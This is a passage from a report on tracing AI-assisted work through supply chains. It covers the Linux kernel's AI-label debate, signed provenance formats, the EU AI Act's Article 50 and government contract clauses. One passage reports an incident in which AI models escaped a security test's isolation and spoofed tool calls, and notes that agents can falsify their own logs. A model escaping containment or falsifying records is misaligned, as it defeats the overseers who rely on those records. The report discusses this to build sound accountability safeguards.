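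This can be read as ordinary protection of company secrets. An employee testing an unreleased model could easily reveal its name in a public commit, and a tool that writes commit messages automatically makes this more likely. Other companies have similar worries. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux maintainer, wrote in July that some companies he knew of refused to let their model's name be shown.

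On the other reading, the feature concealed AI authorship from projects that might have wanted to know about it. The instructions give this reading some support, because a company can protect a code name and still disclose that it used AI, with a line such as "Assisted-by: LLM". The leaked code doesn't show why Anthropic chose the broader rule, or how often its staff submitted unlabelled work to projects that required disclosure. An employee could also have disclosed the AI use separately, for example in a pull request. Anthropic's ordinary customers get the co-author line unless they switch it off.

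The motive makes little difference to someone tracing a contribution. A commit made in this mode looks like one a person wrote alone, so a census like Khosravani and Mockus's would count it as human unless it carried some other trace of AI.

### The Linux kernel adopts a label

The best-documented attempt to make people label AI-assisted code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to the maintainer of one part of the kernel. That maintainer checks the patches and passes them up until they reach Linus Torvalds, who started the project. These people follow custom rather than contracts, but as in subcontracting, the work passes through several people before anyone uses it.

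The argument began in July 2025. In an early exchange on the mailing list, Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the project's servers, objected to putting AI details in commit trailers. He preferred to put them in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and was open to a standard footer there that people could search for in the mail archives.

The trailer prevailed at first. Maintainers discussed AI at their annual summit later that year, and It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed on human accountability and disclosure of tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to document the policy but not to enforce it. Levin explained in the commit adding the document that AI assistants would be able to read and follow the rules. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026 and calls for the tool's name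 and the model's version.

The project's own program for checking patches for mistakes didn't recognise the new label, so Levin proposed a fix in March 2026 in *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag*.

### Three weeks of argument in July

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed replacing the tool and model names with the single word "LLM". He complained that the history had started to work like free advertising for AI companies, and said he would rather drop disclosure completely. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, answered the same day. From memory, Corbet (2026) gave two reasons for recording the model. The project could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't want to guess whether either would ever prove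 useful.

He also counted 706 commits with a label in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He wrote that the project should either get serious about enforcing the rule or drop it.

The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the rule. He argued that many people ignored it, that it advertised commercial products, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Laurent Pinchart replied that another kernel document would still ask contributors to disclose such tools. Brauner (2026) suggested letting the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide. That would suit the maintainers, but anyone tracing a fault would have to find out which parts had required the label, and when.

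Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the label. He wrote that he didn't care about statistics or which name appeared, but that he reviewed a patch differently if a model had helped with it. If he suspected a contributor had left the label out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

Others thought that asking about AI use wouldn't work. One developer wrote that people could simply deny it and probably already had, and that the rule therefore penalised honest contributors. Someone replied that a contributor who hides AI use also loses something, because kernel development depends largely on trust. Schilke and Reimann's experiments support both points.

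Another participant saw no more reason to credit a model than to credit a search engine, and cared only whether the patch passed review. This view is reasonable for a short patch that a maintainer can test in full.

Several people wanted to know what the model had done, which a label of just "LLM" doesn't show. Brauner quotes a developer who offered sample labels ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev had tried a more serious version, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and reported that it was easy to teach an AI tool to write it. This format would have shown which part of the work involved AI, the second of the client's four questions. None of the proposed formats had a place to record who had checked the work, which was the third.

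On 22 July Corbet submitted the shorter label for approval in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), but was nervous about applying it without a consensus. He wrote that at least one maintainer had been removing the labels from patches before accepting them, which seemed to undermine the whole policy, and asked whether the shorter label would be enough to end the practice. When a maintainer removes the label, the public history can contain no sign of AI even if the contributor followed the rule exactly.

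### October 2026

About thirty senior Linux kernel developers met in Prague on 8 October for their annual summit. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) summarises Corbet's LWN report of the meeting. Of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version, 1,884 (about 10%) carried the AI label, roughly double the share in July. But Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models.

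Airlie's guess is about people, and nobody knows what share of changes involved AI. The table shows what the 1,884 labels would mean under three assumptions.

| Changes that really involved AI | Share of those with a label | AI among the unlabelled changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 22% |
| 60% | 17% | 55% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

A maintainer can learn something from an AI label that is present but very little from a missing one, just as the client could learn very little from the reports that arrived without a disclosure.

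Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed, and he worried that a compulsory label would discourage people from using the tools. Few maintainers had been asking contributors about AI. Shuah Khan still found the label useful, and Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested "Not-assisted-by" instead, which Arnd Bergmann said would help in deciding whom to spend time on. But the meeting agreed to end the requirement, and Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day. Even Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

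Pinchart still objected. He thought the project needed a way to set expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, the lowest-level language programmers normally use. His point was that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. He spent much of his reply attacking bans on AI, and he left open whether contributors who understand their code should also say how they made it. He had given a better argument against written rules in January, when he observed that people who submit careless AI patches don't label them.

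Linuxiac noted on 16 October that the project had not yet merged the change. The Linux kernel guidance published in early November no longer had a section on the label, which suggests that the project had merged the change by then.

### Why the cover letter stays behind

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the LWN report as saying that the maintainers still wanted to know how people make patches, but agreed that the commit message needn't record it. The suggestion was to put the information in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had proposed fifteen months earlier.

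When a maintainer accepts a set of patches, Git copies each patch and its message into the history, but the cover letter normally stays in the mailbox. Some maintainers choose to paste its text into the merge commit. A single patch often has no cover letter, but its author can write a note below a line of three dashes. Reviewers see the note, and Git discards it when applying the patch.

The kernel's mailing lists have public archives, and many commits link to the email they came from, so a patient investigator can often find the cover letter years later. One command can list every commit with a given trailer, but searching the archives for AI use means guessing how each contributor worded the disclosure, unless the project adopts something like Ryabitsev's standard footer.

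The information is harder to recover further down a supply chain. A chip company may adapt the kernel for its processor and pass it to a phone maker, which changes it again. Each company receives the code, perhaps with its history, and would have to look up the original emails commit by commit. The chip company's own changes may have no public email at all. A private contractor's cover letter can stay with the client who received it, just as the embankment analyst's covering email stayed in the engineer's files.

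The July argument was partly about these two uses of the information. Kroah-Hartman wanted it while reviewing a patch. A cover letter works well for that and has room for more than a one-word label, such as what the model did and what nobody has tested. Corbet wanted the information for searches made years later, for which a cover letter is a poor substitute. Most of those searches depend on knowing which model helped, so replacing the model's name with "LLM" would already have defeated them.

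Low compliance with labelling is also less of a problem for such searches than for review. If a model turned out to write a certain security flaw, and only a tenth of its commits were correctly labelled, investigators could still find examples of the flaw in those commits. They would still have to search the unlabelled code, but the examples would help them recognise the flaw there.

LPAR similarly complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a language model introduced a defect. The post also argues that the kernel could lose the protection of the GPL, the licence that requires companies to share their source code if they distribute a modified kernel. In the United States, people can claim copyright only in the parts of a work that humans wrote, and the post argues that if nobody can identify those parts, nobody can enforce the licence. This probably goes too far, because most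 of the kernel's code is older than these tools and its human authors keep their rights in it. The argument is stronger for a new file that a model mostly wrote, where the human author might have to show which parts were their own.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project has introduced a reviewing bot called Sashiko, and that developers run several leading models on each patch to catch invented findings. The maintainers can't tell whether one of those models also wrote the patch unless the contributor has named it.

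The guidance that replaced the label does include one useful disclosure rule. An AI assistant that fixes a bug must state whether it could not build or test the fix, or reproduce the fault. Maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports, according to the guidance. In the embankment example, a similar rule would have required the analyst's model to report that nobody had checked boreholes 21 to 60. The engineer needed to know that more urgently than which model had classified them.

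## Signed provenance records for code and documents

Anyone who can edit a commit message can add, change or delete an AI label, and the next firm in the chain may have no way to tell. A cryptographic signature makes such changes detectable. Software companies already use signatures to stop attackers from inserting malicious code into a product on its way to the customer, and several groups are adapting the same tools to record AI use.

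A signature depends on a hash (also called a digest), a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same code. To sign a file, the author's software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the author should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

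### A chain of signed statements

in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, joins such signatures together. Each link signs a statement that lists the files it received, the files it produced and what it did in between. The next link's inputs must have the same hashes as the previous link's outputs. If they don't, the files changed on the way.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out the format. The "subject" lists the finished files and their digests, and the "predicate" holds whatever the signer wants to state about them. The embankment analyst's record might look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters and plain names where the real format uses web addresses:

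```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "soil-section.docx", "digest": {"sha256": "22bb"}},
    {"name": "strength.xlsx", "digest": {"sha256": "33cc"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "document-work v1",
  "predicate": {
    "inputs": [
      {"name": "borehole-logs.zip", "digest": {"sha256": "11aa"}}
    ],
    "aiUse": {
      "model": "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5",
      "parts": ["soil classes", "strength script", "draft text"],
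      "humanCheck": "boreholes 1 to 20 of 60"
    }
  }
}
```

The signature goes in a wrapper around this text. The "aiUse" field is made up for the example, because in-toto lets whoever defines a type of statement decide what its predicate contains. If the two firms above the analyst also signed statements, the council would receive three.

| Signer | Inputs | Outputs | AI use stated |
|---|---|---|---|
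| Analyst | Borehole logs (11aa) | Word file (22bb), spreadsheet (33cc) | A model classified the soil, wrote the script and drafted the text |
| Specialist firm | 22bb, 33cc | PDF (44dd) | None added |
| Consultancy | 44dd | Final report (55ee) | None added |

The council would work backwards from the report. Its software would hash the report, get 55ee and find the consultancy's statement that lists 55ee as an output. That statement lists 44dd as an input, which matches the specialist firm's output, and so on back to the borehole logs. DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework* describes the MATCH rule, which automates this comparison. If a resident asked about borehole 41, the council could see within minutes that a model had classified it and that the analyst hadn't checked it.

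The chain tracks only whole files. The consultancy copied one table and four conclusions from the PDF, but its statement shows only that the PDF went into the report somewhere. Harmless changes can also break the chain. If the engineer resaves the Word file before signing for it, its hash may change even though the words haven't, and the check then fails just as it would after tampering. Staff who see many such failures may start to ignore them.

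Someone also has to decide which signatures the chain needs. in-toto records this in a layout, a signed list of the steps and the keys allowed to sign each one. The council can't list the analyst's key because it doesn't know the analyst exists. The specialist firm could attach its own layout for its part of the work, but that would reveal that it had hired a freelancer. To avoid revealing this, the firm can sign one statement for the whole soil section and leave the analyst out.

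### What the SLSA levels cover

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software producer creates and protects such records. One track covers the build, in which a computer turns source code into a finished program, and another covers the source code.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the program was built | The code is under version control |
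| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The host preserves the history and issues a record for each revision |
| 3 | The service also resists tampering during the build | The host enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

According to SLSA's *Build*, a level 1 record is trivial to forge, while forging one at level 3 is beyond most attackers. But a build record starts with code already in the repository. The record would look the same whether a person or a model wrote all of that code, so a program can reach the top build level without any mention of AI.

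The source track comes closer to tracing AI use, because it records who made each change. But two people who both relied on the same AI model would still satisfy level 4. SLSA's *Source* also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, which it defines as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An AI agent that any programmer can steer with a prompt doesn't fit that definition well, but a busy firm might apply the exemption to it anyway.

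Claims under the source track cover only the period from when an organisation adopts a level. The service that hosts a repository may also have no information about how code was written on another system. If the consultancy imports a supplier's script in a single commit, it could therefore have strong evidence that two of its staff approved the import but none of how the supplier wrote the script.

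### Putting AI use into the signed record

SLSA lets organisations define their own properties, so a firm could add one to indicate that every change states whether AI helped. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* shows another method, which copies a project's "Assisted-by" commit trailers into an extra field in its build record. Software that doesn't recognise the field ignores it, so other firms don't have to change anything.

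When the script finds no trailers, it writes an empty list, which a client could easily mistake for a promise that nobody used AI. In the Linux kernel, missing labels were very weak evidence that nobody had used AI, and signing the empty list would only make them look more reliable.

A provenance record is more useful when it states explicitly whether AI was involved. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines a type of in-toto statement for AI authorship with the choices "human", "ai-assisted" and "ai-autonomous". If a supplier signs a statement marked "human", the client can hold it to that claim.

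The most detailed design is in *Agentic process evidence*, by Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog. Their signed record ties a commit to logs of the AI sessions that affected it, including prompts, replies and the tools the AI used. The logs can record both the model a user requested and the one that answered, which would help the specialist firm find the six reports made with a faulty version. But the fields for the model and the human reviewers are optional, so a record can follow the format and omit both. The paper describes the system's components but does not report them in operation.

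### Recording AI use line by line

Other formats record which lines of code an AI tool wrote. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, is a proposed common format for this. A record marks ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To look up a line, a programmer runs "git blame" and opens the record for the commit it shows.

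Cursor published Agent Trace in January as version 0.1.0, open for comments. The format lets each tool maker decide where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase, and both decisions matter a good deal in contract work. It also has no signature field, so a firm that wanted to prove a record hadn't changed would have to put it inside something like an in-toto statement.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines of code AI tools wrote. Each time a supported tool edits a file, the extension marks the new lines as AI-written. When the programmer commits, it stores the marks in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit but kept outside its message. A rebase or squash merge creates new commits and would normally leave the notes behind, so the extension rewrites them to match. This means the marks can survive a squash merge, which often loses commit trailers.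 Known gaps include files renamed with Git's "move" command.

The notes can still get lost in a handover. Git doesn't fetch them when someone copies a repository in the ordinary way, and a zipped folder of code doesn't contain them. The notes also contain only links to the conversations, which stay on the supplier's computer or in a separate store. A client that received the notes could see that a model wrote lines 10 to 21 but might be unable to open the prompt.

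These tools also treat edited code differently. If a programmer corrects an AI-written line by hand, Git AI marks the new line as human. *Tracybot* (2026), a similar tool for the editor VS Code, measures how similar the old and new text are and keeps the AI mark if the score is above 0.75. Dana Reed's correction of the abbreviation "SC" in the soil script put boreholes 58 to 60 in the right class, but the change was small enough that Tracybot might still mark the line as AI-written. A thorough enough rewrite of an AI draft would remove the mark, even though the result would still contain an AI contribution as this report defines it. A client that compares suppliers by their share of AI-written lines would need to know which tool produced each figure.

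### How much of this people use

Few public projects have full records. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 repositories that links recorded AI sessions to commits. Half the repositories had eight or fewer recorded sessions, and 17.6% had only one. In 117 of the 205, no commit counted as AI-authored. Some sessions in those repositories may have produced no code that anyone kept, but a reader of the commit history wouldn't know they had taken place.

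Simpler traces of AI use are more common than signed records, but very unevenly spread. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found some visible sign of AI in 1,945 of 23,237 pull requests, or 8.4%. The database project ClickHouse, which doesn't require disclosure, supplied 2% of the pull requests in the sample but almost 18% of those with a sign of AI. Many of ClickHouse's signs are lines that Claude Code adds by default, so they probably result more from the tool's settings than from the project's policy.

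Commercial interest may change that. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to help measure what its coding tool Codex is worth to customers. An employer that wants to know whether its AI subscriptions pay off has a reason to record AI use even if no client asks. But the arrangement also gives control of the recording tool to a company that sells the AI being measured, and rival tool makers might hesitate to support the tool.

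### When one agent hires another

AI agents now subcontract work too. A coding agent may start three more agents to write tests, search documents and repair a table, each with its own session. Kainan and Hershman's log has a field for the session that started the current one, but the field is optional and doesn't show who had authority to link the two sessions.

A signed delegation would show who authorised an agent's work. Suppose the specialist firm signs a permission for an agent to read the borehole logs and write to one folder until Friday. The agent can then sign a narrower permission for a second agent to edit one table until Wednesday. Anyone checking the table later can follow the signatures back to the firm and confirm that no agent granted more permission than it had. They would still need the session logs to see whether the second agent had done the work properly.

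Work on common formats has only just begun. One draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that publishes internet standards, sets out three questions for holding an autonomous agent accountable, starting with why the agent believed it should act. Another, IETF's *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), has the responsible identity sign a hash of the project's files and puts the signature in a commit trailer. Someone could reword the commit message without invalidating the signature, but a squash merge could drop the trailer. The second draft doesn't specify how to manage the signing keys, but users are expected to follow standard practice and keep them in protected hardware. Otherwise, an agent might be able to read a key stored as a file on its computer.

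An agent that writes its own log can falsify it. Kainan and Hershman cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of a security test. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend keeping session logs out of the agent's reach.

### Content Credentials for documents and media

The main standard for images, video and documents is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record, called a manifest, is stored in the file. It contains assertions, which are statements such as "this program created the file" or "someone cropped it". If the work incorporates earlier files, the manifest lists them as ingredients, each of which can have its own manifest, and a signature covers the whole set.

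An assertion about how the file was created can include a source type. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model generated the content, and a related value covers work that combines AI-made and other material. In the embankment case, the final report would list the specialist firm's PDF as an ingredient, and that PDF would list the analyst's Word file, which would be marked "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Like an in-toto chain, this works only if the software at every step reads the old manifest and signs a new one.

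Ordinary handling often breaks the link between a file and its manifest. As imgkey's *C2PA overview* explains, a "hard binding" ties the manifest to a hash of the file's contents, so compressing a photograph is enough to break it. A "soft binding" uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, which lets someone who finds the picture without its manifest look the manifest up elsewhere. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description. The test measured what viewers saw, so some platforms may have read the credential and not shown it.

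C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists PDF and common Office formats among those that can hold a manifest, but support in the average office is weaker. The program that saves the file still has to write a manifest, and an export to PDF has to preserve it. An engineer with an older word processor would lose the manifest without noticing.

C2PA added support for plain text only this year, in version 2.3. Text has no built-in place for hidden metadata as an image file does, so version 2.4 offers three ways to attach a manifest, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Web pages use a tag, and source code can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment. For other text, software encodes the manifest as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a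 programming library for this last method, the standard reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible.

Even a record stored in invisible characters would be of little help to the consultancy. If it copied one paragraph of the soil section, it might miss the characters because they were in another paragraph. If it did copy them, the hash would no longer match the shortened text. Any program that removes unusual characters would also delete the record.

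### A genuine signature on a false statement

If the analyst signs a record stating that a person classified every borehole, the signature will be valid even if that is false. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature doesn't show that a record's claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. C2PA says the same of its own format, in which creators choose what to include and validation checks only that the record is well formed and unaltered. For builds, SLSA treats provenance as a claim and relies on the build service to record it accurately.

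A provenance record starts at the first signature, so anything copied in before then looks original. An analyst can copy a model's draft from a phone, retype the headings and sign the result as their own. Even cameras, which sign pictures as they take them, have had this problem. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service after a user showed that one camera, in multiple-exposure mode, could sign a picture made from an image without credentials.

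Publishing the records more widely doesn't help with either problem. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a system that puts a hash of each AI-assisted change on a public blockchain, at a modelled cost of $18 to $35 per 10,000 changes. Outsiders can check that a record existed at a certain time, where it falls in the sequence, and which key submitted it, but not whether the operator invented the prompt beforehand. The system does prevent some lies. For example, a supplier who learns in November that a model was faulty can't replace its name in a record published in March.

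A missing record is harder to interpret than a false one. If records are voluntary, a missing one could mean that the supplier used no AI, never installed the tool, or deleted the file. Kainan and Hershman propose a gate that rejects any delivery without a valid record. A supplier who wants to hide AI use must then sign a false statement, which takes more nerve than saying nothing and leaves the client with evidence if the truth comes out.

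### Letting the AI tool keep the record

The AI tool itself is the best place to record AI use, as it produces the text. A record that the AI provider signs on its own servers doesn't depend on the analyst's honesty or memory. No one can recreate that record later, because running the same prompt twice may give different outputs (TODO Group, 2026). TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source teams, describes an experimental system called OpenFab that writes the code, runs the checks, and signs a record that can include human approvals.

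Signed provenance records cover only the tools that take part in the system. An analyst can run a model on a laptop without producing a signed record. Full logs also take up a lot of storage, and shortening them can make them less useful. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), which describes work under nuclear quality-assurance rules, reports that AI-written summaries of session logs sometimes obscured what the agent had decided.

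Suppliers have good reasons to keep their logs private, since a prompt may contain another client's data or a method that took the firm years to develop. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) suggests recording prompts and replies with each commit, which would help reviewers but would be risky in a public repository. Santos warns that anything published through the blockchain system should be treated as permanently public, so software must search it for passwords first. Git AI scans and redacts conversations and stores them outside Git.

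Logs also show how long the work took. Kainan and Hershman's record requires start and end times. If an analyst quoted forty hours and finished in fifteen, the specialist firm could use the signed record to argue for a lower fee.

As a compromise, the supplier can deliver a hash of the log and keep the log itself. The client learns nothing about the prompts, but in a dispute it can ask for the log and check that the supplier hasn't altered it. The supplier could still delete the log, but the hash would show that there had been one. This would be enough for borehole 41 if the supplier still existed and the contract gave the client a right to ask for the log.

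### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law now makes some of this recording compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty falls on the company that supplies the AI system, so the output is marked at the source. Systems are exempt when they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. The exemption would cover a model that corrects the analyst's spelling, but not one that drafts eleven pages.

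Those who use the systems professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A report on whether an embankment will hold is clearly of public interest, but the council could probably still publish it without mentioning AI. The consultancy and the council could both claim editorial responsibility. The exception also requires that a person reviewed the text, and the engineer's reading of the soil section for plausibility might well count, although nobody compared boreholes 21 to 60 with the logs.

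The machine-readable mark may not reach the council either. Article 50 requires the provider's marking to be robust as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't expressly require a contractor in the middle of a chain to preserve the mark when copying a table into its own template. The article doesn't mention source code, so it is unclear how far "text" covers a script.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. A client who finds no mark should therefore ask when the tool first went on sale as well as when the supplier used it. The Commission has also organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine several techniques, such as signed metadata and statistical watermarks,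 because no single one was reliable enough.

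## Contract clauses, audits and penalties

The council in the embankment example can get access to the analyst's logs only through contracts. The terms in its agreement with the consultancy would have to be repeated in two more contracts that other people wrote.

### A model clause

The illustrative clause below has eight parts. For each part, the right-hand column shows what could happen in the embankment case if the council left it out.

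| Part | Wording | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "AI use" means using a system that generates or analyses text, code, data or images to make any part of the work, however much a person edits the result. | The analyst reworks the model's draft and decides that it no longer counts. |
| Threshold | The supplier must report AI use that affects a finding, calculation, source or piece of code. It need not report spelling correction. | The council gets forty notices about spelling checkers and stops reading them. |
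| Timing | The supplier must report planned use before work starts and actual use with each delivery, naming the model, the part of the work and who checked it. | The consultancy truthfully reports in January that it plans no AI use. The analyst joins in March. |
| Duty to ask | Before each delivery, the supplier must ask everyone who contributed, and keep their written answers. | The consultancy reports everything it knows, which is nothing. |
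| Flow-down | The supplier must put this clause in its subcontracts and require its subcontractors to do the same. | The specialist firm may ask, but the analyst has no duty to answer. |
| Records | Anyone who uses AI on the work must keep the prompts, replies and drafts for six years. | The analyst clears out old conversations in May. |
| Audit right | The client may inspect these records on ten days' notice, through an independent reviewer if they contain another client's secrets. | The records exist, but the specialist firm won't show them. |
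| Remedy | A supplier that fails to report AI use must recheck the affected work at its own cost. If it hid the use knowingly, it must also refund the fee for that work, and the client may end the contract. | The council proves the breach and then has to prove what it lost. |

The disclosure threshold is the hardest part to write. Some of the projects in Hora and Robbes's study asked about "significant" use, but listing the kinds of work that matter is clearer. The list should include "source" because of Deloitte's footnotes. A supplier can still argue that a model which shortened a paragraph didn't affect its findings, even if it changed "may fail" to "will fail".

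The consultancy can meet its duty to ask the specialist firm right away, even if they signed their subcontract last year. A flow-down clause takes longer to arrange, but it requires those below the consultancy to answer and to keep records.

The parts also require different amounts of work. Asking ten contributors for ten minutes each adds up to less than two hours per delivery. Storing six years of prompts safely takes more effort, and a freelancer may charge for that or turn the job down. For a low-risk report, a client could reasonably keep the first four parts and drop the archive.

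### What the signer promises

Many clients would rather have a single sentence to sign. Its wording determines what the signer has to do first.

| Statement | What the signer must do first | If the analyst secretly used a model |
|---|---|---|
| "No AI was used." | Nothing | The statement is false, and the innocent consultancy has broken its contract |
| "To our knowledge, no AI was used." | Nothing | The statement is true, provided nobody asked |
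| "We asked everyone who contributed, and nobody reported using AI." | Ask, and keep the answers | The statement is true, and the council can see who gave the false answer |

The absolute version moves the risk to the consultancy, which may be what the council wants. But a firm can sign it without checking anything, so it provides little information. It can also discourage honesty later, because if the consultancy learns about the analyst's model a month after signing, it can't tell the council without admitting a breach. A clause could reduce this problem by charging a supplier only the cost of rechecking if the supplier corrects its statement within ten days of learning the truth.

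The second version rewards ignorance. K&L Gates could have signed it honestly in *Lacey*.

The usefulness of the third depends on how honestly people answer. In the earlier illustration, 60% of reports contained an AI contribution. If 70% of those who used AI admit it when asked, a report for which everyone answers "no" has a 31% chance of containing one (0.18/(0.18 + 0.40)). The chance rises to 53% if they answer like the Prolific workers surveyed by Sehgal and colleagues, where perhaps a quarter of the AI users admitted it. A client that plans to cut the fee of everyone who says "yes" will get fewer honest answers.

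### The American clause, March to October 2026

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, so its terms can reach many suppliers. It published two drafts of an AI clause, 552.239-7001, then issued a third version in the autumn.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required the contractor to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of award and to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. A freelancer might have needed to give a month's notice before trying a newer model.

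It was unclear which contracts the draft clause covered. GSA meant to insert it in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but never defined that phrase, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* took the clause to cover AI that a contractor merely used while doing the work. On a narrower reading, a contract for an engineering report would not have included the clause.

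Even on the wide reading, the agency would have received a list of systems without learning which part of the work each one did or who checked it. The draft made the contractor responsible for any "Service Provider", meaning a company that provides, operates or licenses an AI system. In the embankment case, that term covers the model's developer but probably not the analyst who used the model. The consultancy would have been responsible for the conduct of an AI company it couldn't control, but the draft didn't require it to question its own subcontractors.

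After complaints from industry, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the contract update it was preparing, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The second draft followed on 17 June and covered only large language models that would process "Government Data", which included material created for the government under the contract. GSA also exempted models built into common products such as word processors, and any whose function was "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured". A consultancy hired to assess an embankment could argue that its analyst's model was incidental in this sense.

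The June draft went further down the supply chain than the March one, with separate flow-down clauses for companies that develop, host, adapt or deliver a model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that a prime contractor could instead collect attestations from these companies, and had to report any known breach within 72 hours.

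| | March draft | June draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | The contract is for "AI capabilities" | A language model will process government data | The government is buying AI |
| Contractor's own AI use | Disclose every system used | Covered if the model processes government data, with exemptions | Outside the clause, with exceptions |
| Below the prime contractor | The prime answers for AI providers | Four flow-down clauses, or attestations | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
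| Prime's duty to vet AI suppliers | Not stated | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Cap on the cost of removing a system | None | A percentage, left blank | 25% of the order |

GSA issued the third version at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause doesn't apply to AI that contractors use internally, as long as the government neither receives nor has access to the tool. The contracting officer, who manages the purchase, can still decide otherwise. In most cases, though, an American agency in the council's position would learn nothing about the analyst's model from this clause.

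### The case for a narrower clause

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, had asked for almost exactly this exemption. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) proposed exempting "AI tools used in the course of producing a professional services deliverable" from the clause. Its members worried that cautious officials would otherwise add the clause to every contract in which an employee might use a chatbot to summarise a document, and that the data-handling and licensing duties would be out of proportion to the risk.

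The Coalition's other main argument was that most contractors buy access to a model on the provider's standard terms, so they can't make the provider change those terms, reveal how it configured the model or stop its staff from reading conversations. It wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose provider refused to cooperate. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which supplies software platforms that run other companies' models, made a similar objection and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

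In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm, a lawyer for contractors, complains that it is unfair for GSA to propose costly disclosure rules for suppliers when federal agencies hid their own AI use. In their 2026 inventories, civilian agencies listed more than 50 uses of AI in procurement or administration and labelled only one as "high-impact", the category that triggers extra safeguards.

These arguments are strong against a data security clause, which is what GSA was writing, but much weaker against a duty to say which part of a report a model wrote, because the consultancy can ask its own subcontractors that without needing anything from the model's developer. GSA dropped the broad disclosure duty along with the rules contractors couldn't follow, so an agency that wants the information must now write its own clause. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics welcomed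 the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### Australia, Britain and Canada

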